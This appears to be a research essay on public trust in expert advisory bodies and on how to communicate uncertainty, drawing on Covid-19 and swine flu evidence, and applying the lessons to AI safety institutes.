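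The largest international study is *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues. They surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, asking them twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was below the midpoint. The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether trust had fallen since 2019, but it counts against the idea that the pandemic left the world with a general distrust of scientists.

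The survey's detailed results are less reassuring. About 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. The second result should worry an advisory body more, because technical skill alone won't improve it.

### Rule-breaking by leaders

The clearest evidence for a cause of lost trust comes from a scandal. In late March 2020, during the first lockdown, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, drove from London to County Durham with his wife, who had been ill, and their young son. Newspapers broke the story on 22 May, and Johnson kept Cummings in his job.

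Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright studied the aftermath in *The Cummings effect* (2020), using a University College London survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. Participants in England rated their confidence in the UK government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, and those in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments. The analysis covered 220,755 responses from 40,597 people between 24 April and 11 June.

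Confidence among people in England fell clearly from 22 May and kept falling over the following days, but it did not fall similarly in Scotland or Wales. This comparison makes the study persuasive, because bad news about the virus would have reached all three countries at once. Something specific to England could still have contributed. For example, England began easing its lockdown earlier than the other two, although it did so more than a week before confidence fell.

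The participants were volunteers, so their average confidence may not match the country's, although this matters less for measuring change within the same group. More importantly, they rated their confidence in governments. The study shows that a political adviser damaged confidence in the government he worked for, but it provides no evidence that people also lost confidence in scientists such as Vallance and Whitty.

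### Were the restrictions to blame?

Lockdowns seem to have increased trust in government early on, although the misery they caused might also have turned people against the authorities. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (2021), by Damien Bol and colleagues, used a survey already under way in 15 Western European countries in March and April 2020 to compare people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after it. The second group trusted their government slightly more.

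Dominik Schraff doubts that lockdown caused the early increase in political trust. In *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), he examined Dutch data from March 2020 and concluded that people were rallying around their institutions out of fear as infections rose. Either way, there is no sign that the first restrictions immediately reduced trust.

Neither study covers the second winter of restrictions or long school closures, when resentment is more plausible. Most of the decline in Republicans' confidence in scientists came in that later period, but so much else happened then that the timing is only weak evidence that resentment caused it.

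Living through an epidemic may itself reduce trust in scientists. *Revenge of the experts* (2021), by Barry Eichengreen, Cevat Giray Aksoy and Orkun Saka, found that people who had experienced earlier outbreaks between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted scientists less later in life, though they thought no worse of science itself. If Covid-19 has the same effect, today's young adults could trust scientists less for decades, whatever any committee did.

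### Errors and reversals

The CDC's reversal on masks caused no immediate collapse in Americans' confidence in scientists. Critics who say the experts were wrong too often and changed their advice too abruptly usually cite it as the American example. The CDC had advised healthy people not to wear masks, then began recommending face coverings for the general public on 3 April 2020. Pew's survey later that month recorded the highest confidence in scientists of the whole series, though Pew didn't ask about the CDC, and people may have reinterpreted the reversal afterwards. KFF found that trust in health agencies fell most notably after the vaccine rollout, which began in December 2020.

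The party split also counts against this explanation. Democrats and Republicans received the same advice, with the same errors, from the same agency. If the errors alone had destroyed trust, Democrats should have lost some confidence in scientists too, but they barely did. It's plausible that Republicans objected more to the burdens the advice imposed and so had more reason to notice when it was wrong, but that would mean errors and politics together reduced trust.

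Agencies can also recover from errors. The CDC's rating in Gallup polls fell from 60% in 2013 to 50% in 2014, the year two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, but had risen to 66% by 2017. After Covid-19 it stayed at about 40% for four years. The CDC's mistakes over Covid-19 affected far more people, and Covid-19, unlike Ebola, became a lasting dispute between the parties.

The evidence that errors reduced national trust is mostly correlational. Researchers have run randomised experiments on how the wording of uncertain advice affects trust, but these can't explain why national opinion changed over several years.

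### Partisanship and political control

Partisanship fits the American data best, but it describes who lost trust more than it explains why. The events of 2025 come closer to testing it as an explanation, because control of the CDC changed and the parties swapped places in how much they trusted the agency.

Most of the fall in Democrats' trust in the CDC came after Kennedy's first two months in office. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) notes that the Harvard poll was conducted in April 2025, about two months after he took over. At that point 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations, but a year later 34% did. If Democrats had simply been reacting to a Republican administration, most of that fall should have come earlier, so the new leadership's actions probably mattered as well.

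People's own accounts support this. In January 2026 the administration narrowed the childhood vaccine schedule, a change Kennedy predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF found that among people who had heard about the change, 53% said it lowered their trust in the health agencies and 14% said it raised it. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that the agencies' recommendations were too influenced by their leaders' personal beliefs. These answers are weaker evidence than the Cummings study, since people often misjudge what changed their minds, and someone who already dislikes Kennedy will readily blame him.

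There was no comparison group either. Trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% in the same year, even though Kennedy doesn't run them. Either the damage spread from the federal agencies or Americans were losing trust in government for other reasons. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*, found lower ratings for most federal departments, which gives some support to the second explanation.

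Party affiliation explains only part of the decline in trust. Perlis and colleagues found that trust in doctors and hospitals fell in every demographic group, and adjusting for political affiliation did little to change which groups had low trust. Politics probably explains more of the change in trust in the CDC than of the change in trust in doctors.

### Has the public heard of AI safety institutes?

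There is very little evidence about what the public thinks of AI safety institutes. No major poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many people have heard of AISI or its American counterpart, or whether those people trust the institutes' findings. The closest surveys cover regulation or who should test AI.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The survey found that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. It also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. AISI has no such power, so support for strong regulators isn't evidence of support for AISI.

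Americans seem to prefer safety testing by independent experts to testing by the government. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to, and fewer wanted the companies to. AISI's staff are technical experts who work for the government, so it's unclear which group the public would put them in.

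When Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% already had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

An AI safety institute that few people have heard of has little public trust to lose, but it could become well known suddenly, as SAGE did in March 2020. Pew's 2016 survey is useful because it shows what Americans thought of scientists before Covid-19. Nobody seems to have collected a similar baseline for the AI institutes, and it will be too late to collect one after a major incident.

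## Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust in an expert body only a little, if at all, as long as the body says how large the uncertainty is. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without an admission of uncertainty. On average, the admission made no difference to trust, and 23 of the 28 studies found no effect.

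Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust, and they have some reason to. Vague admissions do reduce it a little. Openness about bad news can also make people less willing to follow advice, even if they trust the adviser more.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, distinguishes two levels of uncertainty. The first, direct uncertainty, is doubt about a fact or number itself. In early 2020, for example, the best estimate was that 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 would need hospital care, but the true figure could plausibly have been between 10% and 34%. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, a large difference for anyone planning how many hospital beds are needed.

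Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind a number. SAGE had this kind of doubt on 22 January 2020, when it decided that the data from China were too poor to produce a reliable worst-case scenario.

A figure can have little direct uncertainty and a lot of indirect uncertainty. A country that tests only hospital patients can count its confirmed cases almost exactly and still not know how many people have the virus. Experts usually express direct uncertainty as a range, and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a label such as "low quality".

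### Ranges and vague admissions

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. In the first, everyone read a short text containing an official figure, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the writers of the report for trustworthiness, from 1 to 7.

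The number's average rating was 4.52 when it was given without uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small gap between the first two could be due to chance. The report's writers were rated 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 in the same three cases.

Researchers usually report such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that the vague sentence reduced trust in the number by *d* = 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. The range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source (0.03). If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.55 means that about 65% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the plain figure would trust it more than one who read the vague version. For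 a *d* of 0.03, the percentage would be 51%, where 50% would mean no difference in trust.

Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. An institute should worry more about people losing trust in the institute itself, and the range did not cause that.

Wording mattered too. Readers didn't notice any uncertainty when the text only said "estimated" or "around". A range worked best next to a central figure. Readers trusted the number less when they saw a range on its own or a figure followed by "±". They also considered the unemployment figure about equally uncertain whether the range was half or twice its original width, so they need to be told whether a range is wide.

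The same team then tested this on visitors to the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019 the site showed them different versions of a story about unemployment, which had risen to 3.9%. Some versions added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as other readers did. The 1,531 people who answered the questions had chosen to do so, and about three quarters were men, so they weren't typical of the public.

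The vague sentence gave readers less information than the numerical range did, so the experiments may show a dislike of vagueness more than a preference for numbers over words.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. They used the 17% estimate for hospital care among older people. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points.

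Unemployment and hospital rates are facts about the present, but ministers mostly want to know what will happen next. Kerr's team therefore also showed 2,309 people in Britain either a figure for current deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Showing this wide range had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. But people who saw the range didn't consider the forecast any more uncertain than people who saw only the central figure, so many of them may have overlooked it. Readers who overlook a range won't trust an institute any less, but they won't learn how uncertain its forecast is.

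Some results are less favourable to openness. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) reports a Norwegian trial in which adding a margin of error to a plain-language statement of certainty made the information seem less trustworthy. In the parallel American trial, the drop was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The 2019 review also describes older studies in which 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when a fair number of people reacted badly to the range.

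Researchers have studied indirect uncertainty less, and admitting it seems to reduce trust more. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider et al., 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which people were given an estimate of how well eye protection prevents Covid-19 infection. People trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, when the evidence was labelled low quality than when it was labelled high quality. This is the right reaction if the evidence is poor, but it gives officials who want people to wear eye protection a motive to leave the label off.

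### Forecasts under political attack

During the pandemic, people usually heard about forecasts from politicians, some of whom were attacking the scientists who made them. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, studied this with five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Criticism of the science from leading Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans did. That may be because Americans in 2020 expected Republicans to criticise the scientists and so learned little when they did.

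Kreps and Kriner also found that people who saw projected Covid-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. Kerr's team found no such effect in Britain, but they had asked about trust in the people who produced a particular figure, whereas Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general. Epidemic models had also become a partisan issue in America by then. Ranges may not reduce trust in a calm setting, but they may be riskier when politicians are already looking for reasons to dismiss a forecast.

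Downplaying uncertainty in projections increased support for science-based policies in the short term, but when the projections later changed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall.

### Openness about bad news

Health authorities can be certain that a vaccine has drawbacks and still prefer not to mention them. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when they do mention them. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some read vague reassurance, and others read an open account of a vaccine's good or bad features.

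In the experiment, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The results support keeping quiet about drawbacks if an agency cares only about next month's vaccinations, but disclosing them if it will need people to believe what it says about the next vaccine.

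In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared whole messages instead of single sentences. In April 2021 they showed unvaccinated British adults under 50 either a text from the National Health Service website, which called the vaccines "safe and effective", or a balanced rewrite. The rewrite presented vaccination as a choice, gave trial results and side-effect rates, and said that nobody yet knew how long immunity would last. Among the 1,959 people who read one of these two texts, average trust was practically the same (5.28 for the official text, 5.39 for the balanced one), and so was the intention to get vaccinated.

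The effect depended on readers' existing attitudes to the vaccines. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more than the official, persuasive one and mentally argued with it less. Only the most enthusiastic readers, about 14%, trusted the official text slightly more, and their trust was very high whichever text they read. The official text therefore worked less well on the doubters, the people such campaigns are mainly trying to reach.

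A second experiment, with 1,034 people, used government arguments for a new nuclear power station. This time people trusted the balanced text more on average, by *d* = 0.17 for the information and 0.20 for its producers. But the persuasive text produced more support for building the plant. Petersen's vaccine research also found that the message people trusted more was less effective at winning their agreement.

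The balanced messages combined several changes, so nobody can tell how much admitting uncertainty contributed. Both official texts also argued in favour of something, whereas an AI safety institute is more likely to issue a warning. A balanced message might do less well against a warning.

### After a confident claim fails

Most of these experiments end once people have read the message. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) added a second step. In November 2020, 328 people in Britain were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was definitely 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections.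 Both groups then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

The two groups trusted the representative equally before the bad news. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell more among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell more.

The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range of 50 to 70%. It still did better, so the benefit can't have come from giving a correct range. Perhaps people forgave the error because the speaker had warned them that the data were incomplete. We can't tell from this experiment, because the cautious version differed from the confident one in several ways besides the range. The sample was also small and 71% female, and participants were reacting to a fictional announcement.

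A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle, then told them that the finding had changed. The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns argue in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (2024) that politicians, too, may soften the reaction to a disappointing outcome by saying beforehand that it is possible.

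### Who loses trust, and over what?

Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust seems to depend on what people already believe. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on vaccines with 600 people and another on extreme weather with 1,001. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust when the evidence supported people's existing beliefs and increased it when the evidence contradicted them. Someone who is sure that vaccines are dangerous may find a claim that they are safe more honest if it admits some uncertainty.

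This could explain why so many studies find an average effect of zero, because the gains and losses cancel out. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their immigration experiment and found none. However, their text reported both that net migration from the EU was the lowest since 2013 and that it was still adding to the population, which gave both sides something to agree with.

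The source of the uncertainty also matters. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a message slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09), while disagreement among experts made people's attitudes slightly worse (−0.12). An earlier survey, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), found no case in which revealing expert disagreement had a positive effect.

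That gives committees a reason to settle their arguments in private, as SAGE and its sub-groups did. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, recommend a united front only where experts agree. A committee that presents a consensus when its members disagree is making a confident claim, and Batteux's results suggest it may lose trust if the dissenters turn out to be right.

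### One message and many years

These experiments are good evidence that a clear, quantified admission of uncertainty does little immediate harm to trust, but weaker evidence that it builds trust. Van der Bles and colleagues never found an increase. Petersen's team did, but they tested openness about known drawbacks rather than uncertainty.

This evidence doesn't show how people come to regard an institution over years. Most experiments measure reactions to one message within minutes. Dries and colleagues found in their 2026 review that most also used invented situations with no real communicator, so participants had no history of trust or resentment towards the source. Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, know of no research on what happens when the same body admits uncertainty repeatedly. SAGE did so for two years, and an AI safety institute may have to do it with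 every new model. Its audience could grow used to the caveats or tired of them.

Surveys cover longer periods but can't isolate the cause. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms. People who already distrust vaccines have reason to blame those who informed them, so this is only weak evidence that concealment does lasting damage.

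### What does "likely" mean?

An expert body that states its uncertainty needs to do so consistently. The IPCC, the international climate panel, gives its authors two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between its sources as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. The likelihood scale roughly corresponds to direct uncertainty and the confidence scale to indirect uncertainty.

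British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" of seven terms, from "remote chance" to "almost certain", and rate their confidence in a judgement separately. The yardstick comes from the Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, so the department already has a standard vocabulary for uncertain threats. But similar words have different meanings on the yardstick and the IPCC scale.

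| Term | IPCC | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely / highly unlikely | 0–10% | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | about 25–35% |
| Likely | 66–100% | about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly likely | 90–100% | about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | about 95% or more |

British intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists don't. An AI safety institute that employs both, and advises ministers who read reports from both, can't safely use the word without giving a number.

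Even people in the same office disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how the public interprets the IPCC's probability terms. Readers took them to be less extreme than intended, reading "very likely" as well under 90% and "very unlikely" as well over 10%. Writing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (more than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and a later study found the same in samples from 24 countries. The number has to be in the sentence because most people will not look up a key in an appendix.

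Stating probabilities as numbers also lets outsiders check an organization's record, which they can't do with a phrase like "a serious possibility". If an institute calls a hundred events "likely (55–75%)", then between 55 and 75 of them should happen.

### How do AI bodies express confidence?

AI bodies mostly express confidence in words rather than numbers. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but was severe enough to deserve attention. This is an honest account of the disagreement, but a minister who reads it doesn't learn whether "modest" means 1% or 20%, or how many experts hold each view.

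AISI gives more numbers because it runs tests that produce them. In the summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The only sign of uncertainty there is the word "roughly", and British readers in van der Bles's experiments did not notice similar words. AISI was more explicit about indirect uncertainty when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart in 2024. The institutes called their findings preliminary, said their time and resources had been limited, and added that further testing could change the conclusions.

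When AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about humans losing control of AI, they said that they were highly uncertain but gave no probability. Their wording resembles the vague sentence in the experiments. There is no track record from which to calculate the probability, but intelligence analysts face the same difficulty with wars and coups, and the yardstick is meant for such judgements.

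The following example is invented, including all its figures. Suppose an institute has tested whether a model helps beginners break into computer networks, and writes:

> The model may provide meaningful assistance to unskilled attackers, although considerable uncertainty remains.

A reader can't tell from this how much the model helps, how the institute knows, or whether anything could change its mind. A better version would be:

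> With the model's help, 18 of 60 beginners (30%, range 20% to 43%) broke into our simulated company network. Of 60 others who had only a search engine, 3 succeeded (5%, range 2% to 14%). We think it likely (55–75%) that the model would also help beginners attack real companies. We have low confidence in that judgement because we ran only one two-day test, on a network that nobody was defending. We would lower the probability if beginners failed against a defended network, and raise it if another team got similar results on different networks.

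The ranges here reflect only the small number of volunteers. The confidence rating is low mainly because a simulation without defences may not predict a real attack well. Saying in advance what would change the judgement also prepares readers for a revision, much as the cautious vaccine announcement did in Batteux's experiment.

The second version is about seven times as long as the first, and a journalist short of space will cut the caveats before cutting the headline figure. So the range should go in the same brackets as the percentage, where it is hardest to remove.

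## What happens when a warning or a reassurance turns out wrong?

British pandemic advisers published several frightening death figures that never came true, and critics still cite them as proof that experts exaggerate. Most weren't predictions, though one was already out of date when the public saw it. The World Health Organization made the opposite mistake when it announced in March 2020 that Covid-19 was not airborne. It didn't plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

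The WHO's mistake was more serious, partly because people could have easily reduced the risk by opening windows, and partly because the WHO corrected itself slowly and quietly. Any organisation that advises on a new virus or a new AI model will sometimes be wrong. It can prepare by saying in advance what would change its judgement, dating each version and explaining each change.

### Forecasts, projections and worst cases

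People tend to read any large number from a scientist as a forecast of what the scientist expects to happen. A projection is what a model gives if certain assumptions hold, for example that nobody changes their behaviour. A reasonable worst-case scenario is a planning tool. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) quotes SAGE's explanation to MPs that such a scenario describes "the worst that might realistically happen". The idea is that a country prepared for the worst case can also cope with anything milder.

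Forecasts, projections and worst cases can be wrong in different ways. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance and half of them happen, the forecasts are bad. A projection fails if its assumptions held but the result was different, or if there was no good reason for the assumptions. A worst case fails if things turn out worse, or if it was so unlikely that preparing for it wasted money. A death toll below the worst case doesn't by itself show that the planners made a mistake.

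Worst cases tend to become too extreme because planners combine several bad assumptions. If two unrelated assumptions each had a 1 in 10 chance of coming true, both would come true only 1 time in 100. Britain's plan for pandemic flu assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of the sick would die. For about 60 million people, that gives 750,000 deaths (60 million × 0.5 × 0.025). Officials conceded in one planning document, now in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that such high rates of both illness and death were relatively unlikely. They recommended planning for 750,000 deaths anyway. According to another planning document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the assumptions also ignored the benefits of antivirals, antibiotics and modern hospital care.

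### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

On 16 July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, the UK health department gave planners a worst case of 65,000 deaths. This assumed that 30% of about 62 million people would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the response, reports 457 recorded deaths by March 2010, less than 1% of the worst case.

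Much of the gap came from mild infections that nobody had counted. If 10 people die among 1,000 known cases, the disease seems to kill 1% of those who catch it. If another 19,000 people had it and never saw a doctor, the true figure is 0.05%. Hine found that early modelling was unreliable because the total number of infections was unknown, and that ministers had expected too much of the modelling.

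As data came in, the department published new assumptions that lowered the worst case to 19,000 deaths on 3 September and to 1,000 on 22 October. England's chief medical officer took great care to tell journalists that the numbers were for planning, but the impression still spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. Hine's interviewees agreed that the term "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful because it makes an extremely unlikely event sound fairly likely. She asked health departments to reconsider it, but SAGE used it again at its first meeting on Covid-19.

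By the end of the first wave, the modellers had enough data to forecast the second very accurately, but the government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions. Hine recommended that SAGE release its forecasts regularly. Any single figure would then make less news, and the changes between releases would show people how uncertain the science was.

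The response cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010), and more than half of that went on vaccine deals and stockpiles bought in anticipation of a flu epidemic. Hine still judged the response proportionate. Preparing for a severe pandemic isn't necessarily a mistake if the pandemic turns out to be mild, just as insuring a house isn't a mistake if it never burns down. But Hine also pointed out that ministers could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted them to choose deliberately between the two approaches.

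### 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference, Vallance showed a chart of four modelling groups' winter scenarios, which assumed no further restrictions. The highest line, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December, roughly four times the peak of the first wave.

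That scenario was about three weeks old and already wrong. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, when the actual average was about 260. The new lockdown can't explain the difference because it hadn't started. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, told the House of Commons that the figures looked as though someone had chosen them to support the policy. Vallance told MPs that he had presented the chart as an old scenario and regretted it if that hadn't been clear. Officials also corrected another of that day's charts, lowering the top of its range for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000.

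On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the government for not consistently publishing the data and assumptions behind figures it used in public. It warned that this could confuse people and undermine confidence in the statistics, but didn't rule on whether the scenarios were right. The complaint was modest, but publishing the scenario's date and assumptions would probably have been enough, because any journalist could then have compared it with the latest deaths that evening.

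The danger was real, although the chart was poor evidence for it. The official UK death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021, according to the figures Birch cites. Some people took the chart's failure as a sign that there would be no serious second wave, and they were badly wrong too.

### Omicron

The Omicron scenarios of December 2021 are harder to defend because ministers in England added no restrictions in response to them. On 18 December, SAGE's modelling group summarised what might happen if England kept only the measures already in force, which included masks in many indoor places and working from home. In its scenarios, hospital admissions in England peaked at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day. Actual admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, and deaths in the whole UK averaged fewer than 300 a day at their height.

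Even the lowest scenario therefore had about twice as many deaths as actually occurred. The modellers had mostly assumed that Omicron would be about as severe as Delta, the previous variant. By the end of the month, the UK Health Security Agency estimated that someone with Omicron was only about a third as likely to need hospital admission as someone with Delta. People also saw less of each other before Christmas, and the government sped up booster vaccinations, so this was not a perfect test of the scenarios. But those changes probably don't account for the whole gap.

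The choice of scenarios made the problem worse. Fraser Nelson, then editor of the Spectator, asked Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, why the group hadn't included a scenario in which Omicron was mild. Medley replied that decision-makers are generally interested only in situations where they have to decide something. A mild variant would have required no action, but ministers deciding whether to act need to know how likely that is. If every scenario they see requires action, acting looks like the obvious choice.

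### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning can look false because it worked. If a flood warning persuades everyone to leave town, few people drown, and some will say that the warning was exaggerated.

Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College published the best-known example on 16 March 2020. They estimated that Covid-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if the government took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. SAGE's worst case was similar. Birch describes it as 80% of the population catching the virus and 1% of those dying, which gives about 520,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. The UK locked down a week after the Imperial paper. We can learn very little about the paper by comparing the actual death toll with 510,000, because that estimate was for a country that did nothing.

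This defence can also excuse a bad forecast, because an adviser can always say that things would have been worse otherwise. Outsiders therefore need something they can check, and the most obvious choice is the projection for the scenario closest to what happened. Imperial also modelled strict measures that the government would switch on and off depending on how full intensive care was, and projected fewer than 50,000 deaths over two years. The UK passed that number in November 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the government locked down later than it might have and didn't follow the modelled policy exactly. But the paper seems to have projected too few deaths under the policy most like the real one, despite its reputation for exaggerating.

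Outsiders can check the assumptions too. Imperial assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and later antibody surveys gave figures not far from that. Its assumption that each infected person would infect 2.4 others in a population with no immunity was probably too low. Birch notes that SAGE also assumed 2.4, although a study in The Lancet had estimated 2.7 and researchers at Los Alamos had estimated between 4.7 and 6.6. With a higher number, the wave would have arrived sooner, but the total would not have changed much, since most people would have caught the virus either way.

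Forecasts for the next two weeks are easier to score. People who die of Covid-19 usually die about three weeks after infection, so a lockdown that starts today can hardly affect deaths in the next two weeks. If a forecast of those deaths is wrong, the modellers can't blame the lockdown. For longer projections, they can publish their code so that others can put in what people actually did and see whether the model reproduces what followed. Imperial released code for its model more than a month after the paper, when the country had already been in lockdown for weeks.

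Checking assumptions one at a time also shows which way each one pushes a decision. Birch thinks SAGE's main mistake in early 2020 was to rely too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions. SAGE was pessimistic about vaccines and contact tracing but optimistic about surveillance, which it expected to detect an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before the peak. Its assumption that no vaccine would arrive in time helped persuade it that suppression would only postpone the epidemic. Because a pessimistic assumption can seem cautious and still lead to a reckless decision, planners should test a policy against several bad scenarios instead of one.

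### The WHO on airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and advised people to keep a metre apart. Droplets fall to the ground quickly, but an airborne virus travels in smaller particles that float and build up in a room, so keeping a metre away isn't enough and ventilation matters a great deal.

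There were already signs that the WHO might be wrong. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington. Of these, 53 developed confirmed or probable Covid-19, and two died. It's hard to see how one person's droplets could have landed on so many singers, though people had also shared snacks and stacked chairs.

In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. They asked for precautions such as better ventilation and less crowding indoors. Within days, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated places, but wanted more research. In April 2021 it changed a question-and-answer page to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling small particles, including at longer range indoors. It added the word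 "airborne" that December. When Soumya Swaminathan left as the WHO's chief scientist in November 2022, she told Science magazine that the organisation should have forcefully called the virus airborne, and said, "I regret that we didn't do this much, much earlier."

The WHO's standard of proof helps explain the delay. Infection-control experts reserved the word "airborne" for a few diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, and wanted direct proof before adding another. Capturing live virus from the air of an ordinary room is difficult, partly because sampling equipment can damage the virus. The experts accepted droplets as the default explanation on weaker evidence, mainly that people usually infected those close to them. Floating particles would produce the same pattern, since they are most concentrated near the person breathing them out.

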